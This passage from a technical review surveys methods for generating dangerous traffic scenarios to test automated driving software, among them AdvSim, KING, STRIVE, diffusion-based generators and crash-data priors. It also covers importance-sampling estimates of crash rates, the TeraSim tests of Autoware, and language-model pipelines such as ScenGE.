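An invented version of the cut-in shows the effect of λ. Suppose drivers who cut in leave a gap of 30 m on average, with a standard deviation of 8 m. The program chooses the gap g that minimises g + λz²/2, where z is the number of standard deviations between g and 30 m. As in the adaptive stress testing example, z²/2 measures how unlikely the gap is. The cost is lowest at g = 30 − 64/λ:

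| λ | Gap | Standard deviations from average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 m | 4 | The cars overlap, so the adversary drives into the ego vehicle's side |
| 4 | 14 m | 2 | A tight cut-in |
| 20 | 26.8 m | 0.4 | An ordinary lane change |

If λ is too low, the program finds scenarios in which other road users deliberately ram the automated vehicle, while if it is too high, the traffic is too harmless for the test to be informative. Adaptive stress testing avoids having to choose λ because its reward ranks any crash above no crash.

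A suitable value of λ may not exist. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any crashes, so a model trained on them treats almost every crash as unrealistic.

### Rewriting a recorded scene

Early methods relied on physical limits rather than a traffic model. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) started from 409 six-second scenes recorded in North American cities. For each scene, the program picked a vehicle near the ego vehicle, sampled 200,000 paths it could take, and discarded any that left the road, hit another road user or hit the car that had made the recording. It then used Bayesian optimisation to search the remaining paths for the most dangerous one, running the driving software 75 times per scene. Because the recorded driver's path stayed clear, every scene had at least one safe solution.

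Moving a vehicle also changes what the lidar would have measured. The program deleted the vehicle's points from the recording, filled in the background it had hidden, inserted the vehicle in its new position and removed the points now behind it. The new scene had matching sensor data, so the test covered perception as well as planning. In one scene, changing a bus's path led the software to hit a pedestrian.

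Across four driving systems, the average share of scenes with a collision rose from 14% to 33%. However, each system planned only once and followed that plan for five seconds, while a real car would have kept correcting it. The adversary could not brake harder than 2 m/s², so it could not make an emergency stop in front of the ego vehicle.

A gradient shows how to change each number to improve the result, which the score from a black-box search does not. Gradients are therefore helpful when there are hundreds of numbers to adjust. CARLA does not provide gradients, so *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) gets them from a simple formula for how a car moves in response to its throttle and steering.

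KING starts with a CARLA route and one, two or four other vehicles driving normally. After each run, it works backwards through the formula for vehicle motion to find how each command to the other vehicles affected their distance from the ego vehicle. It then adjusts all the commands slightly to shorten that distance and runs the scene again, with the ego vehicle free to react. The output is a set of paths that cause a collision. Hand-set penalties keep the other vehicles on the road and away from one another.

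With three minutes of computing per scene, KING caused the planner AIM-BEV to collide in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 68.3% for the best black-box method and 66.7% for random search. AIM-BEV received a perfect map of its surroundings, but KING also caused collisions in at least 80% of scenes with TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar. In about a fifth of the scenes for each system, even a rule-based driver that knew every vehicle's true position had no safe way through.

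Physical limits exclude impossible movements, but a car that swerves across two lanes into the ego vehicle may satisfy all of them.

### Searching inside a traffic model

A few months before KING, *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which searches inside a learned traffic model. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each vehicle's future path into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a path. The possible lists form its latent space. Rempe and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 twenty-second recordings of urban driving, so likely lists produce ordinary driving.

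STRIVE takes an eight-second recorded scene, keeps the first two seconds and changes the other six. It encodes each surrounding vehicle's path as a vector, and fits another vector to the planner's path to serve as a surrogate for the planner that provides gradients. It then repeatedly decodes the vectors into paths, runs the real planner among them, and adjusts the vectors to bring a vehicle closer to the planner. Other terms in the objective keep the paths likely, close to the recording and clear of one another. A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

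As expected, a large weight on the realism term made it difficult for vehicles to hit the planner's vehicle, because nuScenes contains no collisions. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the weight almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to a collision. This gives the adversary the most freedom to depart from ordinary driving while the other traffic still behaves normally.

The learned model still helped. When the researchers adjusted one adversarial vehicle's acceleration and steering directly, without the model, its average acceleration was about twice as high (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²), and it hit areas closed to traffic in 16.5% of scenes instead of 10.8%. Its movements were also much less likely under the traffic model, but this measure favours STRIVE, which uses the same model to choose its paths.

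After causing a crash, STRIVE holds the other vehicles to their paths and searches for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. If it finds none, it discards the scene. A rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, up from 1.2% in the originals, and the search found a safe path for 86.8% of those crashes. The search uses the other vehicles' future paths, which a real driver would not know, so a real driver might not find the safe path in time. Many of the crashes were head-on or from behind, which showed that the planner could not change lanes.

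### Steering a diffusion model

In STRIVE, the other vehicles cannot change their paths during a run in response to the planner. *Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to generate the traffic while the simulation runs. During training, the model learns to recover recorded paths from copies with random noise added. To create a new path, it starts with noise and removes it in 100 steps.

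The program steers this process by nudging the path towards a lower cost as the noise disappears. It rewards the adversary for conflict with the ego vehicle and penalises other vehicles for leaving their route or colliding. It takes a map, the last second of traffic, a choice of adversary and settings such as the desired time to collision, and generates 3.2 seconds of movement for each vehicle. The simulator plays the first part of this movement and then generates the traffic again, so the adversary can respond if the planner brakes.

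A user can also choose the type of collision by drawing a rough path, such as a left turn into the ego vehicle. The program adds noise to that path, and the diffusion model turns the result into something closer to ordinary driving. Chang and colleagues varied the amount of noise, where 0 leaves the rough path unchanged and 1 applies the full noise:

| Noise added to the rough path | Scenes with a collision | Adversary's highest sideways acceleration |
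|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8% | 17.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 14.6% | 2.3 m/s² |
| 0.4 | 17.1% | 2.3 m/s² |
| 0.6 | 9.8% | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.8 | 12.2% | 2.4 m/s² |
| 1 | 14.6% | 1.8 m/s² |
| No rough path supplied | 7.4% | 2.2 m/s² |

The unchanged path causes the most collisions but requires far more grip than an ordinary car's tyres can provide. Adding a little noise makes the movement physically reasonable and removes almost half of the collisions. The effect of adding more noise is unclear because the percentages come from only about 40 scenes, so the difference between 9.8% and 17.1% is three crashes.

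The ego vehicle's reactions also limit how precisely a user can control the result. When Chang and colleagues requested speed differences of −2, 0 and 2 m/s between the ego vehicle and the adversary, they got 0.9, 1.3 and 1.9 m/s. Some adversaries hit other vehicles before reaching the ego vehicle, and some crashes were the adversary's fault.

Later work changed the method's objective or speed. *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (2024) maximises the user's preferences subject to limits on realism, which means choosing a limit instead of a weight. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) steers the model in a compact latent space to reduce delay. It describes the tension between realism, control and efficiency as recurring.

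### The return of crash data

A traffic model trained on ordinary driving has no examples of how people behave just before they crash. Its adversarial vehicles may drive normally until the program steers them into the ego vehicle, whereas real drivers often brake or swerve. Two recent methods use crash data to correct this.

Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, selected 144 crash scenes from about 1,000 traffic surveillance videos and extracted the approximate paths of 385 people and vehicles involved. They labelled each manoeuvre by whether it had made the situation safer or more dangerous, and more than half had made it safer.

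There were too few crash scenes to train a traffic model. Stoler and colleagues therefore first trained a network on ordinary driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using rules to label behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe. They then refined it with the crash scenes. The network places similar behaviour close together. To create an adversary, a separate prediction model proposes 32 paths. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's path in earlier runs, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

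The researchers used this rule in two existing generators, SEAL and closed-loop adversarial training, which creates new attacks as the driving software learns. Both had used hand-written measures of danger to choose paths. With RCG, the tested software completed 39% of the scenes from each generator, up from 33% with the original SEAL and 32% with the original closed-loop adversarial training, so the attacks were milder.

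They were also somewhat more realistic by one measure, the Wasserstein distance, which describes how far apart two distributions are. Here it compared the adversaries' driving with how the same vehicles drove in the original recordings. For acceleration, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.117 with SEAL and from 0.291 to 0.281 with closed-loop adversarial training, but for turning it barely changed. Because the original recordings were uneventful, a lower distance does not show that the adversaries resemble drivers who crash.

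*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* introduces CrashSim, a generator that uses crash data more directly. In a nuScenes scene, a vision-language model guided by NHTSA's crash-type statistics picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a conflict. CrashSim then retrieves a similar event from a library of reconstructed SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes. It copies how far the vehicle in that event moved and turned in each half-second, and applies those movements to the chosen vehicle from its current position. The resulting path and the times at which the original driver noticed the risk and reacted steer a diffusion model trained on nuScenes.

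The driver's emergency response took up 32% of the sequence in the real crashes and 22% in CrashSim's scenes, but only 12% when the developers removed the retrieved crashes. Adversaries from STRIVE and another generator, LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating towards the ego vehicle. CrashSim's mix of crash types was also closer to the real one, with a difference of 0.093 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Without the model that interprets the scene, the difference was 0.281. The comparison is partly circular because the developers used the same kinds of crash data to steer and judge the generator.

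CrashSim was used to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and five planners were tested on it. On a normalised scale, the best and worst planners differed by 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and by 0.58 on nuCrash. Learned planners mainly had more severe collisions, while rule-based planners drove less smoothly or failed to complete their routes.

These methods use crash records to model the human adversary, while ordinary recordings provide the scene and any mistakes by the automated vehicle come from the software being tested. The crash records contain no automation-specific failures, but this matters less because the adversary is supposed to be human. A few hundred examples may also be enough, whereas a generator trained only on crashes would need many more. However, the methods still partly depend on crash records and inherit some of their weaknesses. For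 example, most SHRP2 crashes were minor, so an adversary modelled on them may not behave like a driver in a fatal crash.

### Retraining on generated scenes

Developers can also use the generated scenes as training data. This helps only if the software doesn't become worse at ordinary driving. Three of the studies measured collision rates before and after retraining on both kinds of scene:

| Study and change to the software | Generated scenes | Scenes the generator had not altered |
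|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: retrained P3, a planner that learns from data | 32.0% → 17.7% | 8.5% → 7.3% |
| Hanselmann and colleagues: retrained AIM-BEV | 100% → 28.6% | 17.5% → 8.1% |
| Rempe and colleagues: adjusted a rule-based planner's settings | 68.6% → 51.4% | 4.6% → 6.0% |
| Rempe and colleagues: added a separate mode for danger | 68.6% → 54.3% | 4.6% → 4.6% |

The unaltered scenes in the KING study were harder than ordinary driving because they were hand-written conflicts at busy junctions in CARLA. The other two studies used recordings of ordinary driving held out from training.

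Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 on difficult scenes chosen from real recordings. Its collision rate fell to 21.1% on the generated scenes and 7.0% on the originals. On the generated scenes, this was about three quarters of the improvement from adversarial training, and on the originals it was slightly better.

Rempe and colleagues' planner became worse at ordinary driving because it used the same settings everywhere, and those that suited emergencies were too aggressive for normal traffic. The separate mode solved this by switching settings when a learned component detected danger. Hanselmann and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of data helped. AIM-BEV had fewer junction collisions (6.1%) when they retrained it only on dangerous scenes, but it completed less of its route.

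Stoler and colleagues report that RCG improved success rates by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, or about three percentage points. Crash rates hardly changed, and most of the gain came from the drivers leaving the road less often. On ordinary scenes, success rose from 50.5% to 52.2% with closed-loop adversarial training and from 54.5% to 55.5% with SEAL. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Even the best driver failed on almost half of the ordinary scenes. CrashSim leaves retraining on nuCrash to future work.

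### Attacks tuned to one planner

A scene that makes one planner crash may be easy for another. Wang and colleagues ran the scenes they had tuned to each of their four systems on the other three. IL imitates a human driver directly, while NMP, PLT and P3 also detect other road users and predict their movements. The table gives the share of scenes in which each system crashed:

| Scenes | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
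|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Tuned to IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Tuned to NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Tuned to PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| Tuned to P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

Three of the systems crashed most often in the scenes designed to attack them. The scenes designed to attack IL were slightly safer for PLT and P3 than the original recordings. Attacks on P3, which had the fewest collisions in unaltered scenes, transferred best to the other systems, perhaps because making P3 crash required a more general danger.

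Timing is one reason adversarial scenarios transfer poorly between planners. Suppose an adversary crosses the ego vehicle's path after four seconds, at the point a planner driving at 30 m/s will have reached. A planner driving at 28 m/s will still be 8 m short of that point, so the adversary may pass safely in front. Attacks on perception can be just as specific to one system. A bus that hides a pedestrian from one system may not affect another that keeps track of people it can no longer detect.

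Comparing planners on scenes tuned against one of them is unfair to that planner. nuCrash avoids this by building every scene around the original human driver's path and testing all planners on the same set. However, it doesn't search for any particular planner's weaknesses.

Old attacks can also exaggerate a new release's progress, because the release is in effect a different planner. When Hanselmann and colleagues gave AIM-BEV more training on ordinary traffic alone, its collision rate on KING's scenes fell from 100% to 57%, although its rate at the hand-written junctions rose slightly, from 17.5% to 19.5%. The adversaries followed fixed paths, so a small change in driving style could be enough to avoid them. To find out whether a release is safer, developers have to run the attack again on the new software. Stoler and colleagues did this with SEAL, which adapts the adversary to each driver's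 earlier runs. Against SEAL's attacks, drivers trained with SEAL and RCG had a success rate of 38%, compared with 31% for those trained without adversaries.

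## Estimating crash rates from deliberately dangerous traffic

Adversarial scenes reveal failures, but not how often those failures would occur in real traffic. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, can estimate that rate from deliberately dangerous tests. The tester makes dangerous events more common by a known factor, then divides the count for each crash by that factor.

### Weighting each crash

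Let x describe everything that happens in one run. Real traffic produces x with probability p(x), and the test produces it with probability q(x). Let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash rate per run is a sum over all possible runs:

rate = Σ I(x) p(x) = Σ I(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged, but the right-hand side is now an average over test runs instead of real traffic. The tester can therefore draw n runs from q and compute:

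estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The ratio w is the importance weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some chance to every run that could end in a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in during one run in 10,000 in natural traffic. The software crashes in 1% of cut-ins and never crashes otherwise, so the true rate is one crash per million runs. If the tester forces a cut-in during half of the runs, each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. One run in 200 now ends in a crash, and multiplying that rate by the weight gives 0.005 × 0.0002, which is again one in a million.

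The gain is in the number of runs. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive how many a tester needs for a given precision:

n = (z/β)² × (mean of (I × w)² / rate² − 1)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and β is the half-width of the interval divided by the rate. For a half-width of 30% of the rate, (z/β)² is 42.7.

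| | Natural traffic | Cut-in in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Mean of (I × w)² | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Runs needed | about 43 million | about 8,500 |

Either way, the tester ends up with a little over 40 crashes, but collects them about 5,000 times faster with forced cut-ins.

Forcing a cut-in in every run would halve the number again, to about 4,200, but the tester would never see how the software drives without one. In the theoretical ideal that Zhao and colleagues describe, every run ends in a crash and has a weight equal to the crash rate, so one run is enough, but the tester would already have to know the rate to build that test.

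### From one lane change to highway traffic

Zhao and colleagues called their method accelerated evaluation. They detected 403,581 lane changes in recordings of everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept about 174,000 in which the following car was closing on the one that had moved in front. They fitted probability curves to the gap and the time to collision. A program then shifted those curves towards danger over several rounds, using the weighted crashes from each round to choose the next shift. The vehicle under test was a simple computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. These are the distances needed to estimate each rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence:

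| Event | Natural driving | Accelerated test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the vehicle gets within about 30 feet) | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for part of these ratios. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the 2,770-fold reduction comes from skipping the driving between cut-ins, since a closing cut-in happened only once every 7.6 miles on the road.

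A cut-in can be described with three variables, but a highway trip involves thousands, and the weights of successive decisions multiply. Suppose a tester also alters the behaviour of a distant car that plays no part in any crash, so that each of its decisions has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each decision raises the mean square of the weight by a quarter, and the number of runs needed by about as much. After 100 such decisions, the tester needs about five billion times as many runs.

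Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by altering only a few decisions. They first built a simulation of ordinary highway traffic from recordings with 186 million data points. Once a second, every simulated car picks one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), with probabilities that match how often real drivers chose each one in similar situations.

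The program then looks for a moment at which one car could endanger the ego vehicle. For each manoeuvre of each nearby car, it computes:

criticality = probability that a real driver would do this × probability that it leads to a crash

The tested software is a black box, so the second factor comes from a surrogate model. The car with the highest total criticality becomes the adversary for that second. With probability ε, the program picks the adversary's manoeuvre as in ordinary traffic, and otherwise it picks in proportion to criticality. With invented numbers and ε = 0.5, the choice might look like this:

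| Manoeuvre | Probability in real traffic | Predicted chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| Brake hard | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.167 | 0.0006 |
| Carry on | 0.9989 | 0 | 0 | 0.499 | 2 |

A run's weight is the product of the weights at these critical moments. The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the ego vehicle, so the product has few factors.

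Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles in runs of 400 m. Estimating a rule-based vehicle's crash rate to within 30% took 87,400 runs in adversarial traffic, compared with 43.9 million in ordinary traffic, or about 500 times fewer. For a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning, it took 23,200 runs instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. In adversarial traffic, 4.6% of the second vehicle's runs ended in a crash, compared with about one in six million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types agreed with those in ordinary traffic.

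### The curse of rarity

Feng and colleagues could calculate the probability of a crash in simple situations, such as one car following another, and combine the results. In denser traffic, a neural network has to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous, but most of its training data contain nothing dangerous. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Because dangerous events are rare and involve many variables, the network gets very little information about them. The problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

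A network learns by adjusting its parameters along a gradient, which the training program estimates from a batch of examples. Uneventful moments add noise to this estimate, even if their contributions average zero. Liu and Feng prove that when the contributions do average zero, leaving them out keeps the expected gradient the same and never increases the estimate's variance. If the contributions are also about as large in uneventful moments as in critical ones, the variance falls at least in proportion to how rare critical moments are, so with one critical moment in 10,000, it falls by a factor of at least 10,000.

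Dense reinforcement learning, which the same group published in *Nature* in 2023, applies this idea. It removes the uneventful moments from each run, joins the critical ones, and passes the outcome back along the shortened sequence. If a crash depends on three decisions out of 200, the network learns only from those three.

Discarding data is safe only if the discarded moments contain nothing useful to learn, and Liu and Feng acknowledge that identifying the critical moments is difficult. For example, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus is not closing on anything, so a criterion based on time to collision would discard the seconds before the car wrongly moves off.

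The researchers used adversaries trained in this way on two Michigan test tracks, the University of Michigan's imitation town Mcity in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. The vehicle under test was real and the traffic around it was virtual, so a failure could not hurt anyone. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method reduces the required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of one thousand. A real camera or lidar cannot detect a virtual car, so such tests mainly cover planning and control.

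### TeraSim and the Autoware estimates

In 2025 the Michigan group released its traffic simulator as open-source software. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds hazards to ordinary traffic, each with a trigger, a dangerous behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end hazard might become possible when a driver comes within 20 m of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower. The researchers adjust the probabilities until the rate and mix of simulated crashes match real crash data. Crash records therefore determine how often crashes happen, while the scenarios arise during the simulation. The paper reports a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

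Sun and colleagues connected TeraSim to Autoware Universe, the latest version of Autoware, and found a crash that required two unlikely events in a row. A car cut in sharply, and the Autoware car braked to a complete stop. Once the other car had gone, the Autoware car pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it.

A separate cut-in test would probably have missed this. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also gave Autoware 14 tests of individual driving skills. It passed six, including the cut-in test, where it had no collisions in 36 cases but overreacted in 81% of them. Such caution helps the ego vehicle pass a test that counts only collisions, but in continuous traffic the car behind may hit it.

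Both studies estimated Autoware's overall crash rate in simulation:

| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware, crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human drivers, crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Reported ratio | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |

The ratio halved mainly because the human benchmark changed. Measured against 3.00, the 2025 estimate would have been about 1,400 times the human rate.

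Autoware also crashes so often that a tester hardly needs importance sampling to measure its crash rate. At 3,010 crashes per million miles, it would crash 43 times in about 14,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would need about 14 million miles to crash that many times, and the method's value depends on how well it works for vehicles that safe. The Autoware tests were more useful for finding faults. One fault was that the software could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Its developers fixed this after hearing from the researchers.

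Liu and colleagues also drove an Autoware-equipped Lincoln on the real Mcity track, but only to show that such a test is feasible. *TeraSim-World* (2025) extends the platform to generate synthetic data for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions.

### Failures the surrogate does not predict

Importance sampling is efficient only if the tester makes the right events more common. Suppose the software in the earlier example has a second fault that causes a crash 5% of the time when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. This situation also occurs in one natural run in 10,000, so the true crash rate is six per million runs instead of one. The surrogate always brakes in time, so the tester has no reason to make the situation more common.

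In 8,500 runs, half of them without a cut-in, the tester can expect about 0.02 crashes of the second kind, so there is a 98% chance of seeing none. If none occur, the tester reports one crash per million runs, plus or minus 30%, when the true rate is six times as high. The interval does not reflect this error because its width depends only on crashes that occurred.

If the tester does see a crash without a cut-in, which is unlikely, the estimate becomes far too high. Such a crash has a weight of 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a crash after a cut-in, so a single one raises the estimate to about 236 per million. Over many repetitions the low and high estimates average six per million, so the method is still unbiased, but a tester normally makes only one estimate. Measuring the combined rate to within 30% would take about 12 million runs of this test, compared with seven million in ordinary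 traffic.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, demonstrated the problem in a simulation of overtaking. They tested a standard driver model but used a more conservative one as the surrogate. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate in ordinary traffic. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester may underestimate the crash rate of a vehicle that is unsafe in situations the surrogate handles safely.

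Automation-specific failures are especially likely to fall into this gap. Feng and colleagues' surrogates were simple models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes, with no perception errors and no rule about making way for a school bus. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving also takes place in such ordinary conditions, so the figure does not show that they are riskier than others. But a surrogate could easily rate many of the moments before these crashes as safe, and the test would then contain no more moments like them than ordinary traffic does.

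Comparing the result with ordinary simulated traffic would reveal the error, but this is practical only for simple vehicles. Feng and colleagues' 141 million runs in ordinary traffic took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores. Sun and colleagues needed 936 hours for about 6,000 runs with Autoware. At that pace, 141 million runs would take about 2,500 years.

### Natural traffic and better surrogates

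Feng and colleagues' ε is one safeguard. Because the adversary sometimes drives as in ordinary traffic, every manoeuvre that real drivers make remains possible, and no single decision can have a weight above 1/ε. The best setting varied between their two vehicles, as these average numbers of runs show:

| Vehicle | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 185,000 | 152,000 | 114,000 |
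| Trained by reinforcement learning | 9,400 | 2,270 | 6,010 |

They recommend 0.5 as a compromise between speed and robustness.

Mixing in natural traffic does not solve the problem in the invented example, where half of the runs already had no forced cut-in, but it does let the tester report more honestly what is known. If those 4,250 runs pass without a crash, the formula used for road miles gives an upper limit of 3 / 4,250, which means, with 95% confidence, that failures outside cut-ins cause no more than about 700 crashes per million runs. That limit is about 700 times the rate the tester reported. Lowering it to one per million would take three million natural runs without a crash.

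A tester can also use several surrogates, so that a failure predicted by any of them becomes more common in the test. When Yang and colleagues combined three surrogates with different driving styles in equal shares, the estimates converged to the right rate for all three vehicles they tested. They then adapted the shares to each vehicle. In a preliminary phase of 35,000 to 49,000 runs, a program sought out situations in which the vehicle's chance of crashing differed most from the surrogates' prediction, and adjusted the shares to reduce the difference. These are the average numbers of runs needed for the estimate itself:

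| Vehicle | Ordinary traffic | Equal shares | Adapted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driver model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
| The same model with other settings | 70.1 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

The adapted test is about 45 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. This is a much smaller gain than Feng and colleagues reported, though the driving situations also differ. The first vehicle was an easy case because it was identical to one of the surrogates, and the program gave that surrogate a share of 95%.

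Adaptation cannot find a danger that all the surrogates miss, because the program learns only from situations that at least one surrogate predicts to be dangerous. Yang and colleagues say the surrogates must be diverse enough to cover every situation that is critical for the tested vehicle. A tester cannot confirm this in advance if the vehicle is a black box. Research on adapting surrogates has continued, for example in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025).

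Testers can rely less on surrogates if they learn from the vehicle's own near misses. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) replaces the crash indicator with a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision in a run, and estimates how often it falls below a threshold in standard traffic. Testers can use runs that come close to the threshold to decide where to look next. But like the search scores described earlier, this measure doesn't help them find failures that occur without near misses, such as driving through an empty closed lane.

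### Dependence on the traffic model

Every weight contains p(x), the probability of an event in real traffic, so an error in p(x) carries over to the estimated crash rate. If cut-ins happen in two natural runs out of 10,000 instead of one, the same 8,500 tests with the same crashes give twice the rate.

The probabilities that matter most are the hardest to measure, because extreme behaviour is rare in the recordings. Zhao and colleagues described the inverse of the time to collision with an exponential curve. Under that curve, a cut-in at least ten times as severe as the average has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 45 in a million. If the true average is 10% higher, the probability is 113 in a million, two and a half times as much. The interval around the estimated crash rate does not account for this uncertainty.

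Simplifications in the traffic model have similar effects. In Feng and colleagues' highway traffic, cars choose their manoeuvres independently of one another and complete a lane change within a second. Events that the model cannot produce add nothing to the estimate, however many runs the tester performs. For TeraSim's model of Mcity, Liu and colleagues report 2.93 crashes per million miles among human drivers, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is limited evidence that the model is realistic, because the simulator's designers can tune the hazards to match crash data. The comparison also covers only human drivers, and people may react differently to an automated car that brakes to a halt after a cut-in.

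*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the scenario space that is dangerous for a vehicle, without using the probability of each scenario. This requires no large collection of driving data. A crash rate is calculated by adding up the same dangerous scenarios, with each weighted by its probability. Without the weights, a dangerous situation that arises every day counts as much as one that never occurs, and the result cannot be compared with a human crash rate.

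## Scenarios from language models and generated sensor data

The methods described so far start from a scene already set up in a simulator, as a list of parameters or a recorded drive, but generative models can start from less. A language model can turn a sentence, a rule book or a crash report into code that a simulator runs. A world model can generate the camera images and lidar points that a car would receive in that situation. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies of generative methods, most of which create or alter scenarios, and identifies 27 limitations.

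### From a sentence to a scene

Developers rarely rely on a language model to write a whole simulation program. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) point out in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* that such code often contains syntax errors or contradictions, and that models may add details that are not in the source. Many pipelines therefore have the model fill in a short form (who is on the road, where, and doing what), and a fixed template turns the answers into code. The code is often written in Scenic, a programming language that lets a programmer give a speed as a range and have the computer draw a value from it.

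*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ScenGE, a system that uses a language model to make a harmless scene dangerous. The user describes the scene, such as a car driving round a corner. A program then retrieves relevant entries from a small library of 27 driving rules from American, German and Chinese manuals, 100 questions from driving-licence tests, and 14 crash types from the typology that Najm and colleagues wrote for NHTSA. The language model uses these entries to propose one road user who breaks the rules in a dangerous way, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck.

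The program reduces the proposal to five fields: the road user's type, position and behaviour, the type of road and the state of the traffic light. It puts them into a Scenic template, and the CARLA simulator runs the result. The fields limit what the language model can contribute, because they have no obvious place for details such as a pickup towed backwards or a school bus whose lights keep flashing after the ego vehicle has stopped.

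In the second stage, ScenGE adds ten background cars and records how they drive. It selects the four whose paths matter most to the ego vehicle and the adversary, and adjusts 60% of each path in small steps. The adjustments are meant to bring the cars closer to the ego vehicle, so that it has less room to swerve, and to put them on the line of sight between the ego vehicle and the adversary, while keeping their movements smooth.

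Suppose a pedestrian is 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 4 m to the right, and a van is 10 m ahead and 5 m to the right. The van's distance from the line of sight is:

|10 × 4 − 5 × 20| / √(20² + 4²) = 60 / 20.4 = 2.9 m

If the van moves 3 m to the left, the distance falls to zero and the van hides the pedestrian. The distance would also be zero if the van were on the far side of the pedestrian, where it would hide nothing, so this goal works only together with the goal that pulls the van towards the ego vehicle.

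The background cars then follow their new paths as scripted and do not adjust to the ego vehicle, a weakness ScenGE shares with replayed simulation.

### ScenGE's reported gain

Liu, Guo and colleagues report that ScenGE finds 31.96% more severe collision cases than existing methods. They generated 800 scenarios with each method and ran them on three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, using the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3. These are the average collision rates:

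| Method | Scenarios that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 49.3% |
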